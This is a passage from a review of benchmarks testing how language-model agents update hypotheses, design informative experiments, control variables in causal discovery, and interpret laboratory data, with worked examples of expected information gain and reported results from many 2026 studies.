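A second statistical model used these abilities to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance this model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but the main text attributes it to reasoning ability. Knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%.

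This result supports the defenders of exam questions, since isolated reasoning questions predicted success in tasks with many steps. But it comes from only three models that differed greatly in strength, so almost any score that ranked them correctly would have predicted success well. The 1.5% figure is similarly limited because it comes from two plain scaffolds, neither of which helps the agent keep track of its hypotheses.

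### When the feedback contains the likelihoods

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found nearly the opposite. Ten agents ran simulated chemical reactions to find out which of 20 mechanisms was at work, and two LLM judges scored their reasoning traces. All ten agents scored near the maximum for updating beliefs.

Newer models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because both tested GPT-4o. It scored near the ceiling in this study but revised a hypothesis after refutation in only 21% of its traces in the other.

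The feedback explains more. After each experiment, the software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and gave the agent the negative log-likelihood of each, −ln P(data | mechanism). This supplied P(E | H) in Bayes' rule for every hypothesis under consideration. If two mechanisms started out equally probable and one has a value lower by 2, it is now e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. To score full marks for updating, the agent had to name the mechanisms with the lowest values.

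An agent identifying a molecule has no such list. It has to think of candidate structures, predict the spectrum of each, and notice where the predictions differ from the measurement. The two studies are therefore consistent if models are good at adjusting their beliefs when told how well each hypothesis fits, but much less reliable when they must work this out themselves. This does not explain the isopropyl ester case, in which the agent had the right comparison available but disregarded it.

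The scoring also differed. Kuroki and colleagues rated individual replies, whereas in the other study a single lapse could mark a whole trace. The independent experts in Kuroki and colleagues' study checked the scores for two skills that varied more between models, but not the scores for belief updating.

### Asking newer models for probabilities

A tester can avoid the problem of unwritten updates by asking for a probability after every result. In October, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* The model receives a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. It then receives up to 16 results from related published experiments and, after each one, states the probability that the hypothesis is true. A direct experiment,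 which the model is not shown, determines the correct answer.

On average, the models raised their estimates after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones, and barely moved them after inconclusive ones. This is some evidence that current models revise their hypotheses, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they ignore most evidence. But their updates were larger than the results justified and depended on the order in which the results came. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the same evidence doesn't affect the final belief.

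Both models estimated probabilities poorly. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better. Both tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were too low, given that half of the hypotheses were true. A low starting point may be sensible outside the benchmark, since most drugs probably don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their probabilities but worsened their ranking. Training a much smaller model on such problems worked better, lowering the score to 0.177.

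The benchmark supplies the hypotheses in this test, so the test cannot show whether a model would give up an idea it had thought of itself and defended for twenty steps.

### Playing Wason's game with language models

Rule-discovery games require the model to give up its own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven model configurations a triple of numbers and 45 turns to find the hidden rule. On each turn, the model stated a guess and then proposed a triple to test. Success rates ranged from 6% for the small Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that their own guess ruled out tended to do better, as did Wason's participants who tested this way.

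The researchers also tried instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One is to take a property of the last triple and test its opposite. Another is to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Together, these raised the average success rate of the six configurations that reason at length from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the two-rule instruction lowered the average from 19% to 13%, possibly because it gave them more to keep track of.

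A model can improve without running more disconfirming tests. Turning on extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model then tested far fewer triples that didn't fit its guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things, partly because models have probably read about the original puzzle. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a small primate, and may guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of 100 games, while GPT-5 Nano won only 12%. On about half of its test turns, GPT-5.2-Chat got an answer that refuted its current guess.

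The hypotheses that GPT-5.2-Chat tried next also seem to have mattered. In 92% of the games it lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as that every item starts with the same letter. Lost games last longer, which leaves more room for odd ideas, but they still show that a player can replace a wrong hypothesis with a worse one.

Jhaveri and colleagues count a game as won if any of the 45 guesses is right, even if the model later drops that guess. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), a study for the AI company Hugging Face, also measures whether a model's stated confidence is high when it has found the rule. It uses Eleusis, a card game in which a secret rule determines which cards the player may lay down. On each turn, the model plays a card and states its best rule and its confidence in it. It can also make a formal guess. A wrong guess loses two points, and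 waiting a turn loses one. Under this scoring, the model should guess once its confidence exceeds two-thirds.

GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, but on average it had the right answer for 4.6 turns before committing to it. Most models were instead overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

Bayes' rule suggests one reason for this. The denominator has to include every rule that fits the cards, so a player who thinks of only one will be nearly certain of it. In one game, the rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its guess but added restrictions on suits that happened to match the cards so far. Simpler rules fitted the same cards, and a player who had considered them would have been less confident in the complicated one.

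### Keeping an explicit record of beliefs

Several groups have responded to these failures by building scaffolds that make agents write down their beliefs. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's version, each hypothesis has an entry with a probability, which the agent can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, GPT-5.5 proposed a textbook explanation for how certain atoms arrange themselves, gave it a probability of 0.50, and lowered this to 0.14 after testing it. But no hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, and it is impossible to tell from the record whether the agent was right about all of these or didn't test them hard enough.

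*EvoBelief* (2026) uses a similar record that the agent can add to but not rewrite. The record excludes software errors, such as a failed connection, because they are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

A record makes an agent easier to check but does not necessarily improve its conclusions. The best evidence of improvement comes from DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps several rival causal models, which share observed variables but can differ in their causal links, equations and hidden factors. Before running an experiment, the agent writes down what each model predicts. If a prediction fails, it changes the part of the model that seems responsible, then checks the revised model against all the earlier results. This check catches the common mistake of making a change that explains the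 newest result but no longer fits an older one.

With this scaffold, GPT-5.5 passed 56% of the worlds on a single attempt, compared with 7% without it. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 38% and 2%. Both models also needed fewer experiments. There were probably only 11 worlds, judging from the percentages, but gains this large are unlikely to be luck. The 1.5% figure from the two plain scaffolds is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds in general.

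Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about revision. They sorted the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on two discovery benchmarks and found that in about a quarter of them the model had recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. They also tested a scaffold that reruns every hypothesis on all the data after each experiment and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then divides its belief among the hypotheses, and must review the whole record before its answer becomes final. The scaffold reduced failures to revise, and removing the belief updates made the results worse.

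Both scaffolds change several things at once, including how the agent chooses experiments, so the record itself may explain only part of the improvement. Both also express each hypothesis in a form a computer can run, which may matter more. The software can then calculate what the hypothesis predicts, much as the fitting program did for the agents in the kinetics study. PiEvo, another method that Zhao and colleagues tested, instead revises principles written in ordinary language, and it raised GPT-5.5's score only from 7% to 9%.

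## Designing experiments that tell rival hypotheses apart

An agent needs relevant results to revise a hypothesis, and those results depend on the experiments it chooses. In the BigTrak puzzle, one program gave a different result for each of four rival rules, while another gave the same result for all of them. Statisticians can quantify how well an experiment distinguishes rival hypotheses, and some benchmarks use this measure to judge the experiments that language models choose.

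### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956, as a way to compare experiments when, in the words of *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, "one's purpose is simply to gain knowledge". It starts from the entropy of a set of hypotheses, which is a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and certainty has 0. The expected information gain of an experiment *d* is the average amount by which its result would reduce the entropy:

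EIG(*d*) = H(before) − Σ P(*y* | *d*) × H(after result *y*), summed over the possible results *y*

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and a researcher can run only one of two tests. Both tests are positive with probability 0.9 if A is true. If B is true, the first is positive with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8.

| Test and result | Chance of this result | Probability of A afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
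|---|---|---|---|
| First test, positive | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.469 bits |
| First test, negative | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.469 bits |
| Second test, positive | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.998 bits |
| Second test, negative | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.918 bits |

The first test leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty whichever way it comes out, so its expected gain is 1 − 0.469, or 0.53 bits. The second leaves an average of 0.85 × 0.998 + 0.15 × 0.918 = 0.986 bits, so its expected gain is only 0.014 bits. The researcher would have to run the second test at least 37 times to learn as much as from running the first once.

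The second test looks better than it is because someone who believes A predicts a positive result and gets it 85% of the time, much as Wason's participants kept hearing "yes". *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that expected information gain equals the mutual information between the hypotheses and the result. In practice, a good experiment has a result that the researcher can't predict now but could predict if they knew which hypothesis was true.

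If the four BigTrak rules are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is correct has an entropy of 2 bits. Running the long program removes all of this uncertainty, while running the short one removes none.

A researcher who runs several experiments can repeat the calculation after each result, starting from the updated probabilities. But the calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, warn that the method works only as well as its model matches reality, and that simple rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model. None of the 20 BigTrak students began with the correct rule, so calculating the information gain from their first ideas would have led them to experiments that were excellent for telling several wrong rules apart.

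### Two early interactive tests

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first benchmarks to score language models by information gain. It has ten simulated environments built from published scientific models, on subjects including predators and prey, the growth of sea cows, and how people choose between money now and more money later. The agent describes an experiment in words, receives a simulated result, and can do this up to ten times.

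One environment simulates a spreading disease, and the agent chooses when to count the infected. Suppose healthy people become infected at a rate of either 0.5 or 1 per week. After ten weeks nearly everyone is infected at either rate, and in the first hour almost nobody is, so counts at those times would barely help tell the rates apart. After about 1.4 weeks, half the population is infected at the lower rate and three-quarters at the higher one, so an agent that understands the question will count at around that time.

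Gandhi and colleagues compare the information gain of the agent's experiment with that of the best of 100 random experiments, and call the shortfall regret. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models they tested, the largest of which are now several generations old. Qwen2.5-32B had higher regret but still predicted well in some environments, so skill at choosing experiments and skill at prediction don't always go together. Telling the models what the environment represented often made their predictions worse after ten experiments. In some cases a model made an unwarranted assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the origin, and kept it as results came in.

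The software computes the regret score from the true model of the environment, so the score favors experiments that help estimate the unknown numbers in the correct equation. An agent that doesn't yet know the equation may sensibly use a few experiments to find its general form and get a worse score for doing so. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent only fills in the details of a predefined type of experiment, and that experiments cost nothing.

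*Auto-Bench* (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler puzzle, in which the agent has to map a hidden network. In the social version, the agent picks a person, and the numbers held by that person and all their friends go up by one. In the chemical version, the links have a direction, and changing one molecule gives every molecule downstream of it a random new state. The agent proposes a complete map after each result, and it has twice as many rounds as there are people or molecules. GPT-4o solved every social network of three or five people, but only 30% of those with ten people and 15% of the chemical networks with ten molecules.

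These failures probably have little to do with choosing experiments. In the social version, which makes up half of Auto-Bench, an agent that picks each person once, in any order, will see every friendship within half the allowed rounds, so a clever plan works no better than any other orderly one. GPT-4o must therefore have had trouble keeping track of the results, or have kept picking the same people. The run ends as soon as the agent's map is correct, so the agent never has to decide whether it has enough evidence.

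### Telling twenty reaction mechanisms apart

In the benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues, the choice of experiment matters a great deal. The previous section used it as evidence about belief updating, but its main purpose is to test planning. The 20 candidate mechanisms are ways in which a catalyst could turn a starting material, the substrate, into a product. In some, the catalyst has to be activated first, in others its molecules pair up, and in most of them it gradually stops working. Kuroki and colleagues simulated 200 reactions, ten for each mechanism, and gave the agent five rounds on each:

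1. The agent chooses the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product.
2. A simulator runs the reaction and records the amounts of substrate and product at six times, with some noise.
3. The agent learns how well each mechanism fits all the data so far.
4. The agent says which mechanisms are still plausible and chooses the next concentrations.

A run counts as a success if the true mechanism fits the accumulated data best, even if the agent names the wrong one. This makes accuracy an unusually direct measure of how well the agent designs experiments.

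Kuroki and colleagues compared the agents with two methods that use no knowledge of chemistry. Latin hypercube sampling fixes all five experiments in advance. It divides the range of each concentration into five intervals and uses each interval once, so that the experiments are spread out. After each round, Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth curve that uses the concentrations to predict how much entropy will remain, then tries a point where the prediction is low or very uncertain.

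| Method | Correct mechanism fits best after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Latin hypercube sampling | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The three strongest agents beat both baselines. With 200 reactions, the standard error of the difference between two of these figures is about five points, if we ignore that all the methods were tested on the same reactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 14.5 points over Latin hypercube sampling is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 5.5 points could be.

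Bayesian optimisation is also a weaker baseline than its name suggests. The remaining entropy depends on all the experiments so far, but the curve predicts it from the latest concentrations alone. This may be why the method did no better than five well-spaced experiments chosen blindly.

#### Good rivals and poor tests

The LLM judges' scores suggest where the weaker agents went wrong. The judges rated each trace from 0 to 2 on four steps:

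- belief update, or naming the mechanisms that the fits support;
- hypothesis discrimination, or saying how those mechanisms differ;
- discriminative experiment design, or choosing concentrations that probe the difference;
- predictive reasoning, or saying what each mechanism predicts for the chosen experiment.

Almost all the agents did well on the first two steps, and most of the variation was in the last two. Two traces from the same reaction show the difference. In both, the leading candidates included mechanisms in which the catalyst must first be activated and one in which it must bind a second molecule of substrate. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an experiment with very little substrate and a lot of catalyst. The reaction should stall if it needs a second molecule of substrate, because the first binding step uses up nearly all the substrate, but continue if it needs only an activated catalyst.

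Mistral Large 3 identified the same rival mechanisms and correctly noted that activation is reversible in one of them. It then added some product at the start to test whether the catalyst would "reset". But the reversible step releases a substance other than the product, so the experiment did little to distinguish the mechanisms. The agent also didn't specify what measurements to expect under each mechanism.

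The judges' scores for experiment design put the ten agents in nearly the same order as accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.92), and their scores for prediction put them in a fairly similar order (0.74). Weaker agents could name the right rival hypotheses but had trouble devising a test to tell them apart. The evidence is better for prediction than for design, because chemists who scored a sample of the traces agreed with the judges more consistently on prediction. The judges also never saw how informative an experiment was, so a persuasive description of a poor experiment could score well.

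#### Instructions that improved only the traces

If agents fail because they skip a step, telling them to carry it out should help. Kuroki and colleagues rewrote the prompt to spell out all four steps and ran nine of the models again. Scores for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but accuracy rose for two and fell for seven, by at most 5.5 points. All the accuracy changes were small enough to be chance. The results show no sign of a benefit to accuracy, though the uncertainty on each change was about eight points either way, so a modest benefit for some model remains possible.

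In a second variation, Kuroki and colleagues removed the descriptions of the mechanisms and left only the labels M1 to M20, with the fit of each. Without the descriptions, an agent can't work out that one mechanism needs more substrate than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 57.5% to 44%, below the Latin hypercube baseline. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 61% to 60.5%, which raises the question of whether it had been using the descriptions to choose experiments.

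Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage over the baselines therefore did not depend on the kind of reasoning that received full marks in its traces. It may have known from general chemistry which concentrations tend to be informative, or learned from the fits as it went. Kuroki and colleagues caution that similar scores could come from two different strategies, and the agent did spread its experiments more widely without the descriptions. Still, a good explanation in a trace is weak evidence that the explanation produced the experiment. *ACED-Bench* (2026) cites a similar reason for caution, a study in which agents behaved much the same when their feedback was shuffled.

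#### Leaving the choice to a program

The most accurate method was a program that calculated an approximate expected information gain. Before each round after the first, it took 100 possible experiments, simulated what every mechanism would produce in each, and picked the one with the largest expected drop in entropy. The comparison with the agents is uneven because they had no simulator, but it suggests that a laboratory with a good simulator and a short list of hypotheses should let such a program choose its experiments.

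A language model can then add hypotheses to the list, which the formula does not do. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes such a system. A program weighs the current hypotheses using Bayes' rule and runs the experiment that should best separate them. When even the best hypothesis predicts badly, the program prompts GPT-5.6 Luna for new ones, which is the language model's only role. Murphy reports that the system needed fewer experiments than rival methods to reach the same accuracy, but the advantage was not uniform. On three sample laws of enzyme chemistry, after 15 experiments, Murphy's system and an earlier one that relies more on a language model each predicted two of the three accurately.

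### Holding other variables fixed

The kinetics agents had a list of mechanisms to tell apart. Often a researcher has only a list of variables and wants to know which affect an outcome. The standard tool is the controlled experiment, which varies one factor while holding the other relevant factors fixed. Teachers call this principle control of variables.

Suppose that X1 drives X2, and X2 drives Y:

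X2 = 2 × X1 + noise  Y = 3 × X2 + noise

If an experimenter raises X1 by one and leaves everything else alone, X2 rises by 2 and Y rises by 6. This could mean that X1 acts directly on Y. If the experimenter makes the same change but holds X2 fixed, Y doesn't change. The first experiment measures the total effect of X1, including any effect through other variables. The second measures the direct effect, which is zero.

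The opposite mistake is also possible. If X1 also has a direct effect of −6 on Y, the effects of the two routes cancel, so raising X1 alone leaves Y unchanged. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly rule out X1 as a cause.

Which experiment is better depends on the question. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug wants to know its total effect, by whatever route it acts in the body, while a pharmacologist studying how the drug works needs to know its direct effects. The uncontrolled experiment is a mistake only when someone treats its result as a measure of the direct effects.

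Comparing cases that have the same value of X2 can also show the direct effect of X1 without an experiment. Among these cases, Y is no higher when X1 is high than when it is low. Multiple regression makes this comparison for all the variables at once, and in a large sample it would give coefficients of about 0 for X1 and 3 for X2. But the estimates can be wrong if an unmeasured factor affects both a variable and the outcome.

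### Buying evidence in Causal Discovery Bench

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents make this distinction when evidence costs money. The agent has to find which variables in a randomly named set directly cause an outcome Y, and estimate the size of each effect. It can buy observations, which show the variables as they naturally occur, and, at a higher price per case, experiments, in which it sets one or more variables to chosen values in two groups and compares the outcomes. It can also check its remaining budget, and it decides when to submit an answer.

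The usual budget is five times a reference cost. That cost covers a first look at all the variables, then one controlled comparison for each plausible candidate, with a sample large enough to detect the smallest possible effect 80% of the time. The study covers 13 models and 6,727 runs. In 3,802 of the runs, the effects were linear, like those in the chain above. In the other 2,925, the effects on Y followed curves that the agent had to work out.

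#### Where the errors came from

When an agent got a variable wrong, Liu and colleagues looked for the first thing missing from its experiments on that variable. The agent might have run no experiments, run some without holding the other variables fixed, or used too small a sample. They counted all three as failures of experimental design, and these failures made up 94.4% of the errors they could attribute in the linear runs and 84.5% in the nonlinear ones.

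Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate trial, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ready-made dataset for each of 15 systems. The model identified exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the data came from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the data came from uncontrolled experiments on the same systems. It could reason from good evidence but often failed to notice that the uncontrolled experiments measured something else. It was allowed to obtain more data in both cases. Fifteen systems is a small sample, so the gap of five is suggestive rather than conclusive.

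In another trial, the model was given the full causal map and only had to estimate the effects. It ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts, even though the map showed which variables to hold fixed.

The 94.4% share of errors due to design is much less reliable than it looks because it mostly describes one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which made 134 errors, the share due to design was 85.8%.

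The second reason is that the rule ignores all the observational data an agent collected. Liu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by running the regression on the data each agent already had. If the regression gave the right answer for a variable, they counted the agent as having had the evidence.

| What was missing for the variable the agent got wrong | Counting experiments only | Crediting observations too |
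|---|---|---|
| The agent ran no experiment on it | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| No experiment isolated its effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| The sample was too small | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| The agent had the evidence but did not draw the right answer from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| The question was still open when the agent submitted | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The total for the first three rows falls from 94.0% to 31.3% (the starting figure is slightly below 94.4% because some runs had no stored data). The second column is calculated as if agents had done an analysis that they never did, so it exaggerates in the other direction. It still changes the diagnosis, because in about 80% of the linear runs checked, the agent already had enough data to settle the question but failed to analyse it. It should have run a regression before acquiring more data.

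A scripted program that did that, using only observations, found the right causes in 98.7% of trials at the reference cost, which is a fifth of the usual budget. Across six models, the rate on the same five systems was 33%, usually with more money. The linear runs therefore do not require a controlled experiment, and an agent that never ran one was not necessarily making a mistake.

However, the agents' basic actions include no way to run a calculation, so they would have had to do the regression without tools, which is much harder than comparing the averages of two groups. When Liu and colleagues added four simple statistical tools, the agent did better on the smallest budget than it had done without tools on a budget 125 times larger. Some of what looks like poor scientific judgement is therefore probably caused by poor arithmetic. Similarly, in NewtonBench, access to Python let GPT-4.1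 find an exponent it might otherwise have missed.

#### More money, but no more controls

Raising an agent's budget shows whether it experiments more carefully when it has the resources. In the linear runs without tools, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of systems for which the agent identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. The agent used the larger budget to test more variables, but rarely to run controlled experiments. It ran none on the smaller budgets, and on the largest it ran one in only 15% of the runs. On the smallest budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. On the largest, none did, and 81% of the few remaining errors came from experiments that had not held the other variables fixed.

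Accuracy can rise this much without controls because many of the systems don't need them. If no variable acts on Y through another, the total effect and the direct effect are the same. In systems without such chains, uncontrolled experiments accounted for only 1% of the errors, compared with 44% in systems with them. A test using only systems without chains would have missed this problem, and a single accuracy figure for all the systems partly hides it.

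In the nonlinear runs, a larger budget raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 10% to 73%, and raised the median number of controlled experiments from 4 to 14. Liu and colleagues describe this as a stronger effect of budget. However, the nonlinear study used 13 models, many of which run controlled experiments anyway, while the linear study seems to have used only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mix of models may explain the difference better than whether the effects were linear or nonlinear.

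Agents also showed weaknesses in gathering evidence on two other causal benchmarks from 2026. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored agents on how well they recovered the arrows in a causal map under a limited budget. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random maps scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a check on the benchmark rather than an assessment of the models, because the maps have so many arrows that random ones match fairly often.

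Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CausaLab* that agents recovered causal structure better when they mixed observations with interventions, and that even strong agents had difficulty with interventions alone. A major weakness was stopping too early, which was reduced by making the agent check its answer against the evidence. The kinetics benchmark can't measure early stopping because its runs have a fixed length.

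### Models that control variables, and ways to make others do it

Some current models run controlled experiments without being told to. Liu and colleagues gave six models the same 15 linear systems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per system, and the other four ran at most one. Neither price nor size predicted the results well. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small, cheap model, found exactly the right causes in 93% of the systems, more than any of the larger "pro" models in the comparison. In a harder comparison, it scored 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36%, but each model had its own set of 11 systems, which may explain some of the gap.

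Controlled experiments were common in the nonlinear runs. In the breakdown by model, the eight models that received no special instructions, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max, each ran a median of 5 to 12 per system. The models that rarely ran any were Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning, and Qwen3.7 Plus. The claim that language models don't control variables is therefore out of date as a general statement.

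#### A written procedure

Liu and colleagues also tried to get the other models to run controlled experiments. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had previously run none averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per system. Their accuracy was 87%, 73% and 40%, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which needed no procedure.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a prompt can produce the behaviour but not the capability. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra supports this, but two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, and two of the three models that followed the procedure scored higher than both. Following a procedure can apparently make up for much of the missing capability, and models that control variables unprompted can still get the answer wrong.

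The nonlinear runs agree better with the paper's conclusion. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed a median of nine controlled experiments when explicitly instructed to hold every other candidate fixed, up from zero without instructions. The error in its estimated curves halved, from 0.50 to 0.25. GPT-6 Astra's error without instructions was 0.05.

In the kinetics benchmark, by contrast, a written procedure did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that an agent can follow "Hold everything else fixed" in any system without understanding it, whereas "Propose an experiment that tests the difference between these mechanisms" restates the problem, and the agent still has to think of the experiment.

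#### A limit on each purchase

The other remedy was to cap how much data the agent could obtain at once. This raised the share of systems for which the agent identified exactly the right causes from 21% to 64%, and the share of runs with at least one controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. Under a tight cap, the choice among three prompts no longer mattered.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the cap chooses the sample size for the agent. The number of cases needed in each group is about

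*n* = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the spread of the noise and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With σ = 0.32 and δ = 0.5, for example, *n* is about 6.6. The agent did best with a cap of 7, almost exactly the number that the formula gave for these systems. An agent that spends half its money on the first experiment gets a needlessly precise answer to one question and can't afford to ask the others. This explains why the cap led to more experiments, but not fully why more of them were controlled.

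The cap on purchases also makes it harder to tell how much of a benchmark score is due to the model and how much to the benchmark's rules. The same model succeeded three times as often with the cap, which a designer might have added for convenience. Scores from two benchmarks with different purchasing rules are not comparable, even if the puzzles are identical.

#### No hidden causes

Every variable in Causal Discovery Bench is visible to the agent, which affects how far the results apply to real research. Suppose an unmeasured variable Z raises both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. In observational data, Y will tend to be higher when X is higher, and regression can't correct for Z because nobody recorded it. If an experimenter sets X directly, Z no longer affects X, and the average of Y stays the same whatever value X has.

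Hidden causes are the main reason scientists pay for experiments when they already have observations. When there are no hidden causes, regression on observational data solves the linear systems almost perfectly, so an agent can do well without any interventions. If hidden causes were added, the agent would have to recognise which questions its observations can't answer and save its interventions for those. If it couldn't intervene on a variable either, it might have no way to find the right answer, and the best response would be to say so. Liu and colleagues say they have not covered hidden causes, and name CausalGame as a benchmark that includes them, along with biased samples and faulty measurements.

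## Interpreting data and drawing conclusions from it

In Causal Discovery Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned well when it received data from controlled experiments. Scientists often must use less convenient data, from an experiment that partly failed or that someone else designed for another purpose. Interpretation means taking data one did not choose and making the strongest claim they support.

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a compound kills bacteria and has photographs of plates of treated and untreated bacteria. The biologist first reads the measurement by counting the colonies, then analyzes the data by comparing the counts, allowing for variation between plates. If the treated plates have fewer colonies, the biologist may infer a mechanism, such as damage to the cell wall, and then has to say how certain the conclusion is. Several benchmarks from 2026 each focus on one of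 these steps, so their results give a rough idea of where models go wrong.

### Reading the measurement

On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that it built with Ligo, an enzyme design company. The model receives raw gels, colony plates, microscope images and instrument readings. Scientific papers usually show gels that worked, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the charts and images in earlier benchmarks were selected for such papers and may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

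According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article about the release, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, both with a high limit on reasoning. These scores are shares of points, so they are not comparable with FrontierScience's pass rates.

GPT-6 Astra made one of its mistakes in a colony PCR task. Biologists typically use this method to find out which colonies carry an inserted gene. They copy a stretch of DNA from each colony and run the copies through a gel, where shorter pieces travel further, so colonies with and without the insert produce different bands. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the two band patterns but mixed up which one indicated the insert, so it chose the wrong colony. A control lane, which contains a sample of known identity, is meant to prevent this kind of mix-up, and OpenAI lists checking controls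 among the skills that still need work.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots as colonies, which gave a total about 12% above the reference count. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the total understates how many mistakes the model made. If the plate held 100 colonies and the model missed five, it must have counted 17 that weren't there. The total might still be good enough for estimating how many live bacteria a culture contains, since repeat plates with about 100 colonies vary by about √100, or 10, by chance alone. The same reading would be much less useful for picking out individual colonies.

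### Running the analysis

Many instruments produce data that nobody can read by eye. A sequencing machine, for example, produces millions of short fragments of genetic code, and a chain of programs must turn these into a table of which genes are active. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), from the company Edison Scientific, tested whether agents can build such chains. The researchers gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies, an average of 67 gigabytes per study, and up to 24 hours per study to reproduce its main data files. There were 138 of these files across the 20 studies.

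One of the studies concerns roundworms that lack a working copy of the *tcer-1* gene. The agent must identify which genes are more or less active in these worms than in normal ones, do the same for the small RNA molecules that help regulate genes, then combine the results. The prompt specifies the tools, settings and comparisons to use. A web filter blocks access to the original paper and its processed data.

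A program then compares each file with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three numbers:

score = F1(rows) × F1(columns) × CCC

F1 measures how well the agent's list of genes or samples matches the published list, and it falls with every missing or extra entry. CCC, the concordance correlation coefficient, measures how well the values agree:

CCC = 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂ / [*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²]

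Here *ρ* is the ordinary correlation, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each set of values. If every value in the agent's table is too high by one standard deviation, the ordinary correlation is still 1 but the CCC is only 0.67. A file passes if its score is at least 0.80, so a file with 0.92 on each of the three parts fails, because its score is 0.78.

Koch and colleagues chose this threshold after experts rated how well 25 of one model's files kept the biological meaning of the originals. The files the experts approved scored 0.80 on average. Some of them must have scored lower, and the program would fail those despite the experts' approval. This could make the reported scores too low, although the program may also pass some files that experts would reject.

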